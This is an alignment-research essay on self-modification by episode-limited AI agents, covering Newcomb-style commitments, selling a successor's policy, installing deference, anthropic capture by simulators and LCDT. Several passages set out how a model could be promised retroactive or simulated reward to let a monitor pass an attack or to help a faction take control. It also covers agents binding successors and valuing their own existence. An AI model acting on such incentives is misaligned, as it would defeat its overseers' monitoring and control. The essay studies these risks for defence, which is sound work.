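Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 90 percent accurate predictor can rewrite its decision rule at time t, so that it takes one box only when the predictor scans it after t. The expected gain is $799,000 × s, where s is the chance of such a scan before the episode ends. Let that chance be one in a thousand per hour, with the boxes opened immediately after the scan. The rewrite is then worth about $1,600 with two hours of the episode left, and about $13 with one minute left. If the rewrite costs $100, it is no longer worth making in the last seven and a half minutes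 or so. An agent with no time limit would expect to meet the predictor eventually, and would value the same rewrite at close to the full $799,000.

The argument partly depends on the assumption that the agent already acts as well as it can. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often make a learning system try actions that look worse so that it learns more about the world, and that a rational agent may rewrite itself to stop doing this. For an episode-limited agent, exploration that helps only after T is a pure loss, so the agent would switch it off if it could, even with no predictor involved.

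### Promises to a predecessor and to an inspector

In the button game, pressing earns 1 point now and loses 10 in the next episode. At the start of its episode, the agent considers a rewrite that would make it refrain. Its predecessor has already pressed or refrained, so the rewrite cannot affect whether the agent loses 10 points. The agent would give up the point for pressing and gain nothing, so V = −1 − c. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the payoffs but not this calculation. Xu and Hubinger find a gain in refraining only by treating the predecessor's choice as tied to the agent's own. A CDT agent does not treat the choices as tied, either when it chooses a rule or when it chooses whether to press.

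Making the rewrite earlier does not help. The predecessor could have prevented the present agent's loss, but only by giving up a point for an episode it did not care about, and the present agent, which does care, can do nothing about it. A causal reasoner that counted every episode equally would not need a rewrite either, because it would already refrain, giving up 1 point to avoid losing 10.

*Non-myopia stories* describes an acausal trade among successive short-sighted stamp collectors. The first collector gains nothing from the trade, but it might still join because it assigns some probability to there having been earlier versions that took part. An agent's place in the series matters only if the agent already accepts this kind of reasoning. For a CDT agent, the rewrite loses a point whichever episode it is in.

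A commitment to somebody inside the episode can come out differently. Suppose that halfway through, an inspector reads the agent's code and pays 5 points if she concludes that it will not take a certain shortcut later on. The shortcut is worth 1 point, and she reads the code correctly nine times in ten. An agent that remains willing to take the shortcut can expect 0.1 × 5 + 1 = 1.5 points. One that has rewritten itself to avoid it can expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the rewrite gains 3 points before costs. The result depends on when she looks and when she pays:

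| What the inspector does | Reward if the agent stays as it is | Reward if it rewrites itself | Gain before costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the code after t, pays within the episode | 1.5 | 4.5 | +3 |
| Reads a copy from before t, pays x within the episode | x + 1 | x | −1 |
| Reads the code after t, pays in the next episode | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The copy dilemma works the same way. If the rewrite, the copying and the game all fall within one episode, and the original's score counts towards that episode, installing cooperation raises the score from 1 to 2. So a causal reasoner with this time limit still binds itself, but only to parties who check after t and reward it by T.

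The new disposition may also last beyond this episode. The agent rewrote itself to earn 3 points in the episode, and it gains nothing by adding an instruction that restores the old rule at T. If adding that instruction takes any effort, the agent will leave it out, and whatever system runs in the next episode may inherit the commitment.

### Selling the successor, and recruiting it

Now suppose a user whose rating counts towards the episode's reward offers the agent 1 extra point to write a standing policy into its long-term memory, and this policy will reduce its reward in the next episode by 10 points. The loss falls after T, so V = 1 − c and the agent accepts. It would also accept if the offer were a tenth of a point, or if the later loss were ten thousand points, provided the extra reward exceeded c.

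People make milder bargains of this kind. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, mentions that the United States Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, and that car dealers sold on instalments with no payment due for two months. He then asks whether the law should let a man sell himself into bondage for an immediate pleasure. Strotz's recruit would refuse some terms because he gives the coming years some weight, whereas an episode-limited agent gives the next episode none.

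Like pressing the button, accepting the offer gains the agent 1 point now and loses it 10 in the next episode. Xu and Hubinger want an agent that reliably presses the button but never turns itself into a different kind of agent. These requirements conflict if the agent is rewarded for converting. An agent that presses because later losses do not count will, for the same reason, accept a reward now for changing its successor's decision rule. To meet both requirements, designers would have to make the agent object to the rewriting itself, apart from its consequences.

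In the game with two buttons, STOP ends everything and gives the current agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the current agent and gives 10 to the previous episode's agent. The current agent declines to make itself defer, because only its predecessor would benefit and it would end up with −1 point instead of 1.

The agent may still want its successor to defer, because the successor would be deferring to it. If it presses STOP, it gets 1 point and there is no successor. If it presses DEFERENCE and installs a disposition to defer in the next agent, it loses 1 point and later receives 10, for a total of 9. If the installation succeeds only with probability p, the plan is worth 10p − 1, which beats STOP when p exceeds 0.2. If every agent in the series can do this, each has its own reason to keep the series going, and installing deference matters only when a successor might otherwise stop.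 Xu and Hubinger do not discuss this route. They worry that an agent unsure which episode it is in will defer to earlier versions because one of them may be simulating it. Here, the earlier version produces the deference through an ordinary causal plan.

The plan works only if a later event can raise the reward for an earlier episode. This could happen if developers revise their scores after seeing how the work turned out. If the score is final when the work stops, the 10 points come too late to count, and the agent presses STOP. For an agent that cares about its score, T is therefore when the score becomes final, which may be long after the last action.

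Redwood Research discusses a related danger with AI monitors, which are models that check other models' work. A model planning to seize power could promise to reward a monitor retroactively for letting an attack through. As one precaution, Redwood suggests configuring the monitoring software to keep no record of the monitor's work, so that nobody could train on that particular run later. It adds that other retroactive incentives, which would take more resources, might remain. In the formula, the precaution makes T earlier.

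### No reason to change, and no reason to stay

In the button game, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. In the situations that Everitt and colleagues consider, a far-sighted agent also has a reason to stay as it is, which is a stronger protection.

The proof uses induction to show that an agent whose present policy is optimal will install only an optimal policy for the next step. If a policy would act badly after some observation at that step, installing it has a lower expected value now, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability and every later step a positive weight. An optimal agent therefore does not install it. This inference fails if steps after T have no weight, because two policies that behave alike until T then have exactly the same value, however differently they behave afterwards. The theorem still holds for an episode-limited agent, but after T it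 guarantees only that later policies are equally good by a measure that assigns every policy a value of zero.

The indifferent agent that Everitt and colleagues describe does not take into account how a rewrite will change its later behaviour. An episode-limited agent may foresee exactly what a rewrite will do to its successor and still be indifferent, so making it better at prediction would not remove the indifference.

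Zero weight is an extreme case, but a small weight can have much the same effect on an agent that makes small mistakes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that starts out within ε of the best achievable value. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value at step 1 by only γᵗ⁻¹·δ. The agent can therefore stay within its margin of error while installing a later policy that loses, from step t on, as much as

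min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

where 1/(1 − γ) is all there is to lose if each step yields at most 1. Take ε = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the bound permits a total loss by step 67. With γ = 0.5, it permits one by step 9. The more steeply the agent discounts, the sooner its later selves can go wrong without its noticing anything worth correcting.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. They also show that an agent that optimises perfectly does not deteriorate in this way, even if its discount factor is too low. A perfect optimiser that gave later episodes one millionth of the weight it gave the current one would still protect its successors, other things being equal. If it gave later episodes no weight at all, it would have no reason to protect its successors and could abandon them without making a mistake.

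A tie-breaking rule like the one in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which permits only changes that bring a strict gain, offers some protection. Any positive cost c has a similar effect, because a rewrite that gains nothing is then a small loss. Both prevent pointless rewrites, but neither helps against the user with her extra point, or when changing the successor is a by-product of something useful. For example, an agent whose task is to train another model by T will give that model whatever decision rule earns the best score by T.

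The entry *reflective stability* on the forum LessWrong distinguishes reflective consistency from reflective stability. A satisficer, an agent content with any plan that is good enough, will approve of building another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may equally approve of building a maximiser, whose results would also be good enough, so it is not reflectively stable. Similarly, an episode-limited agent will approve of a successor like itself, and of almost any other successor that behaves well until T.

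When options tie in this way, the agent chooses between them based on whatever else it cares about. Suppose that besides reward in this episode, it has a slight but lasting interest in gold coins. This interest hardly affects its ordinary work, because it would give up a point of reward only for more than a thousand coins. But when it chooses between two successors that do equally well until T, it picks the one that yields even one more coin. Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion about reward-seeking models. It thinks small long-term goals are somewhat likely to win out when such a model reflects, because short-term goals tend less to propagate themselves.

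It also gives a reason for doubt, which is that changing one's motivations has near-term effects too. A change might hurt the model's performance in its current work, or violate an inhibition against drifting from what its developers want. In those cases, the choice affects the model's short-term goals, and these may outweigh a faint long-term interest.

Indifference also has an advantage, because an episode-limited agent, unlike a far-sighted one, has no reason to resist a correction to its goal that takes effect after T. Designers can retrain it between episodes without resistance, but so can anyone else who gains access to it.

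### Episodes that stay put and windows that move

An episode has a fixed end, which comes nearer as the agent works. Some short-sighted agents instead look a fixed distance ahead, so their limit moves with them. Strotz explains why this difference matters. A person may weight a future pleasure by its calendar date or by its distance from today. Strotz may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, or discount it because it is weeks away. The weight based on the date stays the same as the day approaches, but the weight based on distance changes. A plan that was best when he made it may then stop being best, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

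If weights depend only on distance, plans hold up only when the weight falls by the same proportion in each unit of time, as it does with a constant discount factor γ. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the general condition. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at time k gives to reward at time t. The agent keeps to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

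d(k, t) = αₖ·d(1, t) for all t ≥ k.

An agent with a fixed lifetime satisfies the condition, unlike an agent that counts only the next H steps, because at every step it gives rewards before the end of that lifetime a weight of 1 and later rewards a weight of 0. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) adopts a fixed lifetime so that an agent facing a series of choices will correctly predict its own later actions.

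Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with a moving window can end up with no reward. At each step an agent may collect a reward and finish, or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next plans to wait once and collect 2/3. At the second step its window includes the 3/4, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits nine times and collects 10/11. One with a discount factor of 0.9 waits twice and collects 3/4.

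At the first step, an agent with the two-step window would want to bind itself to collect at the second. If it expects its next self to wait again, the best it can do without binding itself is to take 1/2 now, so the ability to bind itself is worth 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. It has this motive even though nobody has scanned, copied or predicted it. The sum over encounters misses the motive because it assumes that the agent's goal stays the same until T, but here it shifts with every step. The agent would fix the end of its window, since it wants its second step to serve the window it has now. Son-of-CDT fixes the standpoint of the moment t in much the same way.

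Strotz describes two responses for somebody who expects to break his own plans. He can commit himself in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, which lost him some interest. Or he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz thinks uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often, and the same uncertainty would add to c for an AI agent. Lattimore and Hutter also note that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead and that this seldom causes serious problems, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

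A series of episodes is also a moving window, but it moves in jumps. A window covering steps 1 to 10 is followed by one covering steps 11 to 20, and the two share no steps. With the two-step window, the first and second selves both care about the second step and disagree about what to do there. Such overlap gives earlier selves a reason to bind later ones. Without it, earlier selves are usually indifferent to what later ones do, and have a reason to bind them only if a later act can affect their own episode, as in the game with DEFERENCE.

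Strotz compares a person over time to a family in which the eldest brother controls the estate and dies within the year, leaving it to the next brother. Each brother cares to some degree about all of them, so the current head may set up an irrevocable trust to bind the others. If each cared only about his own year, he would not bother with a trust and would be willing to sell the estate for a good dinner.

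Conflict can also arise within an episode if the agent cares about only part of it. Redwood Research considers a model in which each action seeks only the rewards that training credits to that action. If several actions cooperate to seize control of the reward system, the later ones can decide which actions to reward, and causal reasoners would have no reason to reward the earlier ones. This is Parfit's hitchhiker, with the early actions in the driver's place. An early action that could fix the later ones' behaviour, perhaps by writing instructions for them, would have a causal reason to do so. Redwood Research takes little comfort from the difficulty of such bargains, because rewarding the earlier actions would require almost no sacrifice by then, and a slight regard for them would be enough.

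Steps can differ without conflicting. Under a constant discount factor, which is Strotz's condition for a plan the agent will keep to, the agent at each step is willing to hand control to the next, as Redwood Research observes. The method of Farquhar and colleagues avoids conflict by making the window one step long, so that windows don't overlap. The overseer gives her approval before the step has had any consequences, so nothing the agent does later can raise it, and the agent gains nothing at earlier steps by binding later ones. It also has no reason to keep later steps as they are, unless the overseer marks down actions that would change them.

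### What "this episode" refers to in a successor

Suppose an agent in episode 57 wants high reward in "this episode" and passes that goal on to a successor. "This episode" could then refer to whatever episode the successor is in, so that in episode 58 the successor works for reward in episode 58, or it could still refer to episode 57. The first reading corresponds to Strotz's weight that depends on distance from the present, and the second to his weight that depends on a date.

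Developers who run the same model again will normally get the first reading, which is the one they want, because the model will pursue reward in the new episode. The wording of the goal stays the same, but it now refers to a different episode's reward. The agent in episode 57 doesn't care about reward in episode 58, so it has no reason to want a successor that pursues it. Everitt and colleagues' proof that an agent will keep its goal concerns the second reading, because they evaluate every later policy with the utility function the agent began with.

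If the reward for episode 57 is final when that episode ends, a successor loyal to episode 57 has nothing left to achieve, so the agent has no preference between that successor and one without this loyalty. If later events can still change the score, the agent prefers the loyal successor. Suppose the loyal successor would have a 20 percent chance of raising the score for episode 57 by 10 points. The agent would then give up as much as 2 points to install it, and the developers would have a system in episode 58 that was trying to raise the score for episode 57.

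Both readings assume that the successor can identify an episode. Redwood Research considers it unclear how a reward-seeking model would behave after release if nothing in its picture of the world corresponded to "reward on the current episode". Developers might keep training it during use, or it might act as though it were still in training. Redwood Research also expects concepts like reward to fit poorly once a model considers a much wider range of actions, such as taking full control of the process that rewards it. A successor with such options might interpret the inherited goal in a way its predecessor never had occasion to consider, and the predecessor would have had no reason to settle the interpretation in advance.

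### A long or unclear boundary

A later T leaves more time for somebody to examine the agent and pay it, so more encounters contribute to V. With the chance of a scan used above and a $100 cost, the agent has no reason to prepare for Newcomb's problem if the episode lasts a few minutes, but a strong reason if it lasts a month. The more of its deployment an agent treats as a single episode, the more of the old argument applies to it, because it is closer to the agent without a time limit.

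The agent may also be unsure where the current episode ends. Developers sometimes pool the reward for several pieces of work, and they don't have to tell the model when they do. Let q be the probability that what looks like the next episode is part of the current one. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − 10q, so the agent refrains once q exceeds 0.1. The offer of 1 point for adopting a policy that loses 10 later is worth 1 − 10q − c, so the agent refuses it at about the same value of q. The inspector who pays in the apparent next episode can now influence the agent too. If she is 90 percent accurate and pays 5, committing to her gains 4q − 1 before costs, which is positive once q exceeds 0.25.

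So doubt about the boundary gives the agent a reason to protect its successor only by giving it a stake in what the successor earns. That stake also makes it willing to sacrifice reward now for reward later, which designers wanted the time limit to prevent. With these payoffs, an agent that refuses to sell its successor for a point will also decline to press the button. Making the boundary clearer restores the short horizon and removes the reason for refusing to sell.

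### Will CDT agents accept acausal trades?

Xu and Hubinger's statement that CDT agents will modify themselves to accept acausal trades and counterfactual muggings is too strong even for an agent with no time limit. Such an agent becomes Son-of-CDT, which accepts bargains only with parties who respond to it after the change. These bargains are causal from the standpoint of the agent making the change, because its choice causes the other party's response. If the agent also has a time limit, the statement holds only for such bargains that begin and produce their benefits between t and T.

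In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent with no time limit installs a policy of paying the $100 if the coin has yet to land and the predictor will examine the agent after the change. An episode-limited agent also needs the $10,000 to arrive by T. If that money would come later, the agent counts only the policy's average cost of $50 and does not install it.

Xu and Hubinger made the prediction because CDT does worse than UDT and FDT on many decision problems. For an episode-limited agent, most of those problems fall outside the current episode. They include the bargain that concerned Xu and Hubinger most, in which an agent gives up reward now because its predecessors did the same. A causal reasoner will not rewrite itself to join that bargain at any point in the series.

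*Open Problems with Myopia* is still right in its broader conclusion that CDT fails the requirement never to become or create another kind of agent. An episode-limited CDT agent will bind itself for a reward within the episode, will sell its successor's policy for a small payment, and has no reason of its own to repair a change someone else makes. A later comment on the paper, which reviews the five requirements for models that seek reward, also finds this one hard to guarantee, for a reason unrelated to CDT's poor scores. The commenter argues that long-term values seem likely to prevail when a model reasons at length, and that an agent that cares only about the current episode has little motive to prevent this.

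## When the agent is unsure which episode it is in

An agent may know that its goal covers only the current episode without knowing which episode that is. This uncertainty can make it act as if it had made commitments to instances of itself in other episodes, even though it reasons causally, cares only about its own episode and has not changed its decision rule.

*Open Problems with Myopia* shows how this happens with a variant of the button game in which each step is an episode. Pressing still earns the agent 1 point, but it now costs 10 points to every agent after step 1,000. An agent at step 40 gains by pressing, because the loss falls on others. An agent at step 1,500 is one of those it would penalise, so pressing leaves it with −9. If the agent can't tell where it is, and gives probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth

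1 − 10p

and it refrains once p exceeds 10 percent. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be at any step of a run. A run of 1,112 steps is then long enough to stop it pressing, at step 40 as much as at step 1,100. Each agent in the first thousand steps gives up a point, which protects later agents it does not care about.

Uncertainty has this effect only because pressing would reduce the agent's own reward in some of the episodes it might be in. In the original button game, the penalty always falls on the next episode, so a CDT agent that wants reward only in its own episode will press no matter how unsure it is about which episode it is in.

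Xu and Hubinger give a second example, in which Alice and Bob play a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. If there is a 50 percent chance that their actions are swapped before scoring, defecting against a cooperator gets 2 half the time and −1 the other half. That averages 0.5, less than the 1 for cooperating. Cooperating against a defector also averages 0.5, which is better than the −1 for defecting. So each cooperates whatever the other does, and the same holds for any chance of a swap above one in three. Xu and Hubinger compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair rules because they don't know which position they will occupy. They worry that an agent unsure whether it is in training or deployment will have a similar reason to give up reward now for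 the chance of more later.

### Newcomb's problem from inside the prediction

If a predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent facing the boxes has to consider that it may be the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work out what a causal reasoner should do if it takes this possibility seriously.

If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so taking one box gains $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, taking one box loses $1,000. With even odds, taking one box comes out ahead by

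0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Any chance above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough for the agent to one-box. It is still following CDT, because it thinks its decision influences either the prediction or the real choice, depending on whether it is in the simulation, whereas an FDT agent treats its decision as settling both.

Some predictors don't run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even then, on the grounds that anything that behaves exactly like the agent counts as a copy of it. A causal reasoner could reject this step without contradicting itself, and would then take both boxes as before.

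If the predictor is only 75 percent accurate, the agent also needs a view on how to count its copies. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads she fills the box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes it alone. Heads therefore means one agent and tails means two. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a coin decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice, has the same structure, and philosophers disagree about how to assign the probabilities. "Halfers" say that the agent was bound to face the boxes either way, so it learns nothing about the coin from facing them. They therefore give it a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" weight each position by the expected number of agents in it, which makes the chance 1/3.

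With a million dollars at stake, both views favour one box. With $2,500 in the opaque box they come apart:

| Gain from taking one box | Prize of $1,000,000 | Prize of $2,500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfer following CDT | $249,250 | −$125 |
| Thirder following CDT | $332,667 | $167 |
| Policy judged in advance | $499,000 | $250 |

The thirder's figures are two thirds of those in the bottom row because the expected number of agents is one and a half. Thirding therefore always gives the same verdict here as choosing a policy in advance, while halfing sometimes doesn't.

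### How far the construction reaches

Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that thirding and CDT together permit the policy that looks best in advance, if everything correlated with the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to things that resemble the agent less closely. They describe each dependant (a predictor, a twin or anything else that varies with the agent) by a function F, where the dependant cooperates with probability F(p) if the agent cooperates with probability p.

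Sometimes F can be computed by simulating the agent a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the results. The agent can then reason as though it might be one of those simulations. If F is only continuous (it has no jumps), models with enough simulations can approximate it as closely as desired. If F is also differentiable, the agent does not need simulations. It can instead weight its chance of "being" each dependant by how strongly that dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues call this Generalised Generalised Thirding.

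Under this last approach, a causal reasoner can settle on a policy π if and only if, for every action a,

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0,

where E[u | π] is the utility that the agent would expect in advance from following π. In words, no small shift towards any action would improve the policy. The best policy always passes this test, but others can pass it too.

One of their examples has Dorothea playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must decide twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She believes that Theodora's chance of cooperating at each awakening is F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and followed the majority with probability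 5/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Three policies pass the test:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 36 percent | 1.68 |
| about 88 percent | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available to her, and the middle one is the worst. A causal reasoner that expected to follow the worst policy would see no reason to depart from it.

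The results also depend on F having no jumps. A predictor breaks this condition if it fills the box only when the agent is certain to take that box alone, because even a one-in-a-million chance of taking both boxes would leave the box empty. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable view about self-location makes CDT agree with the best policy. They also require dependants who randomise to do so independently each time, and show that this requirement is necessary.

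### What a simulated agent would have to want

This mathematics assigns utility to the final outcome, and every copy of the agent wants that outcome to be good. The simulated agent takes one box so that the real one will be rich. But an episode-limited agent may want only the reward in whatever run it is in, and then a simulated copy would place no value on a million dollars going to the real agent.

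Suppose an agent in the original button game thinks it is equally likely to be in episode 56 or episode 57. If it wants reward in whichever episode it is in, pressing gains it a point either way, so it presses. If it wants reward in episode 57, pressing gains a point if it is in 57 and loses 10 if it is in 56, for an average of −4.5. It therefore refrains, as it would whenever the chance of being in episode 56 is above 1 in 11. Successors differ in the same way when one works for reward in its own episode and another works for reward in its predecessor's, but here the difference arises for a single agent that doesn't know which episode it is in.

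The same gap appears in the game with the STOP and DEFERENCE buttons, where the agent may be a simulation run by its past self. Suppose it thinks this is 50% likely and expects to defer if it comes to exist. If it is real, deferring earns −1 where stopping would have earned 1. If it is the simulation, deferring brings into existence an agent that will earn −1. Deferring gives a worse reward in both cases, so the agent defers only if it also values existing at more than 3 points. Xu and Hubinger suggest that such an agent might want to exist, but that is a different goal from reward in the current episode.

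A simulator can avoid the whole difficulty by paying the agent inside the simulation.

### Less reason to rewrite

When uncertainty about its location changes what the agent does, it weakens the old argument for self-modification. An agent that already takes one box gains nothing by turning itself into a one-boxer, so only the drawbacks of the change remain. The uncertainty also helps when self-modification comes too late to affect the prediction. Son-of-CDT then takes both boxes, but a causal reasoner that thinks it may be inside the prediction takes one. In Retro Blackmail, a researcher decides whether to release a virus by running the system's old code. The system would have a reason to accept the patch that makes it refuse to pay, since it might be the run he is watching.

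An agent that is unsure which episode it is in can still have reasons to rewrite its decision rule. If Dorothea has settled on always defecting, and Theodora's behaviour will track any change in hers, Dorothea gains about 0.11 by binding herself to the best policy. If she has instead settled on the worst policy, the same commitment gains her about 0.52.

The agent can also have a motive to rewrite itself in the opposite direction, so that it takes both boxes. Suppose a predictor filled or emptied the box last night after simulating only the minute in which the agent will choose. This morning the agent knows it is not in that minute, so it must be real. It also foresees that in front of the boxes it will lose this certainty and leave $1,000 behind. It would therefore pay up to $1,000 to make its later self take both. For uncertainty to keep an agent from rewriting itself, the agent has to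 be unsure at every moment when it could do so, not only when it faces the boxes.

Even then, designers would gain stability but lose the short horizon, since the agent at step 40 gives up reward to benefit agents after step 1,000. Someone else may also be able to decide what the agent gives up its reward for.

### Rewards from whoever ends up in control

Redwood Research considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that outsiders could influence reward-seeking models without ever communicating with them. Whoever ends up in power needs few resources to reward past AI behaviour that helped them, and a model that expects this may start working for the likely winner. The winner could raise the recorded reward for old episodes, or run simulations of the model and reward it there, which is known as anthropic capture.

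Retroactive reward works even on an agent that knows which episode it is in, because it only delays when the score becomes final. Suppose honest work earns 1 point, and a faction with a 1 percent chance of gaining control will later add B points to any episode that helped it. If helping means giving up the point for honest work, it raises the agent's expected score only when 0.01 × B exceeds 1, so B must be above 100. A faction that controls the records can make B as large as it likes. The offer fails if the agent puts no value on scores above some ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, for example, the offer adds at most 0.1 points to the expected score.

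A simulator can influence the agent even if nobody can change the original score later, because the reward arrives within the simulated episode. Suppose a faction has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, but if it wins, it will run 10,000 copies of the agent and give 1 point to each copy that helps it. The original agent gets 1 point for honest work. A thirder expects ten simulated agents for every original, so it gives itself a 10/11 chance of being simulated, and it helps. A halfer puts that chance at just under 1 in 1,000 however many copies the faction would run, so the faction would have to offer it about 1,000 points. The thirder's way of counting makes a causal reasoner do well in Newcomb's problem, but it also lets a simulator gain influence by promising more copies.

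In its earlier work on fitness-seekers, Redwood Research credits Carlsmith with a version of this worry in which a short-sighted AI believes that a future AI has already taken over and is simulating it to encourage it to help with the takeover. Redwood classes such an AI as a schemer because it would behave like one. But its goal may still be only reward in the current episode, and a check of its goal or decision rule would show both as the designers left them.

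Redwood Research expects such incentives to matter most when models do or monitor the highest-stakes work, because many parties would like to influence the models' decisions. Models may also be more likely to suspect that they are in a simulation when doing this work, perhaps because training has rewarded them for recognising tests.

### Do rival simulators cancel out?

One reply is that for every party that might reward an act, another might reward the opposite. If two factions are equally likely to win and would run equally many copies for equal rewards, their offers cancel out and the agent chooses based on its ordinary reward. The same is true when the agent has no idea what a simulator would want, as is probably the case in most everyday programming work, where no future power has an obvious stake in the result.

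But the offers have to match closely. If the agent expects ten copies that earn a point for helping an attack and eight that earn a point for reporting it, the 2-point difference outweighs the single point the original would earn for reporting. A monitor deciding whether to let an attack through can also guess fairly easily what the attacker would want. Developers can try to influence the model's choice too. Redwood Research suggests that they make their own continued control look likely and attractive to the model, mainly by giving it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate.

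### Training an agent to know where it is

Another reply is that developers could train the uncertainty away. Xu and Hubinger ask for this when they require an agent that always thinks it knows who it is. A commenter on their post objects that an agent can be quite sure it is in a simulation. To rule that out, the agent would need to believe that humans created it and that no further intelligence had created or arranged those humans. The commenter calls this a fairly specific belief and doubts that developers can shape beliefs so precisely. For a simulator to influence the agent, the agent only has to think it might be in a simulation and have some idea of what the simulator would reward.

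Xu and Hubinger also mention a design by Cohen and colleagues that plans using only the most probable model of the world. An agent built this way would ignore a 10 percent chance of being simulated. As the same commenter points out, the design does not help if the agent thinks it is probably in a simulation. The thirder above, who puts that probability at 10/11, would act as if it were certain of being in one.

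Ordinary training may not supply the missing belief either. A later commenter argues that current methods, in suitable training environments, teach reward-seeking models to defect in Prisoner's Dilemmas, but guesses that the pressure against anthropic capture is weak or absent because a simulator's incentives will align with those of training. A model that does good work because a simulator might be watching earns the same reward as one that does the same work without considering that possibility. The two would behave differently only if the simulator later seemed to want something else.

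Developers can try to instil beliefs more directly, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) to measure reward-seeking. But a model's belief that it is not simulated might not last, because the model could later encounter evidence against it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) raises a related concern about models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later. Alignment training may change what such a model believes about its graders without changing what it values. Similarly, a model that had only learned to believe it was not simulated would still be willing to follow a simulator if that belief changed.

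Redwood Research is wary of making models overconfident that their developers will stay in control, because false beliefs would probably make them worse at strategic work, and it would consider doing so mainly for monitors. It also proposes training models to respond only to incentives from their developers. Developers would train copies of a model in situations that look identical, give each copy a reward function designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developers' own reward function. If that worked, the model could remain unsure where it was and still ignore rewards from anyone else.

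Certainty would also undo the gain in stability. An agent convinced that it is the real one goes back to taking both boxes. If it expects somebody to scan it later in the episode, it again has a reason to rewrite itself before the scan.

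## Decision rules built to remove the wish to self-modify

An episode-limited causal reasoner gains by rewriting itself when somebody will respond to the change before the episode ends. Designers could remove this motive by making the agent ignore other people's responses when it plans. They could instead leave its reasoning unchanged and arrange its surroundings so that nobody can respond in time.

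*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (Shimi and Hubinger, 2021) proposes lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, under which an agent plans as though its action could not affect any other agent's decision or any later decision of its own. Shimi and Hubinger mainly want to prevent deception. They doubt that anyone can define deception well enough to forbid it, so they forbid all planning that works through other agents' choices. They also distrust time limits because nobody knows how long the limit should be. A short one may make the agent useless, and a long one leaves it time to deceive. LCDT puts the short-sightedness in the decision rule, so it can apply to an agent whose goal has no time limit.

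### How the cut works

An LCDT agent starts with a causal model of its situation, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and labels mark where agents make decisions. It traces every path from its present decision to another agent's decision or to a later one of its own. It then deletes the last arrow on each path.

The diagram now lacks an account of what those other agents will do. To fill the gap, the LCDT agent uses a fixed prior, a set of probabilities for its own action that stays the same whatever it goes on to choose. If π(a′) is the prior probability of action a′, and D is the other agent's decision, the LCDT agent expects D with probability

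P\*(D) = Σ π(a′)·P(D | a′)

and values each action a at

U(a) = Σ P\*(D)·u(a, D).

Since P\*(D) does not depend on a, no action can look good because of what it would lead somebody else to do.

Suppose a person will open a door with probability 0.9 if the agent asks her and 0.1 if it doesn't. The open door is worth 10 points, and asking loses the agent 0.1 points. A CDT agent expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 = 7.9 points by asking. An LCDT agent whose prior probability of asking is 0.5 expects her to open the door with probability 0.5 whether or not it asks. It expects asking only to lose it 0.1 points, so it doesn't ask.

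CDT already treats a predictor's week-old prediction as something the agent cannot affect. LCDT treats a person who is about to hear the agent's request the same way. The LCDT agent can still predict what people will do and plan around it, and can still affect the world by any route that doesn't go through another agent, such as pushing the door open itself. It keeps the accurate diagram for learning and makes the cuts only when choosing an action.

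### The test problems

Shimi and Hubinger test decision rules on a set of small problems. Some problems include a self-modification node, an earlier point at which the agent can choose the algorithm it will use later.

In the simplest problem, a person takes one action with probability 1/4 and another with probability 3/4, and the agent scores 1 if it takes the same action as she does. It should take the likelier action, for an expected score of 0.75. A CDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself beforehand, because the rewrite could affect the score only by changing which action the agent takes, and it would take the best one anyway. The same argument applies to approval-seeking, in which the agent scores 1 if it takes the action that a person wants.

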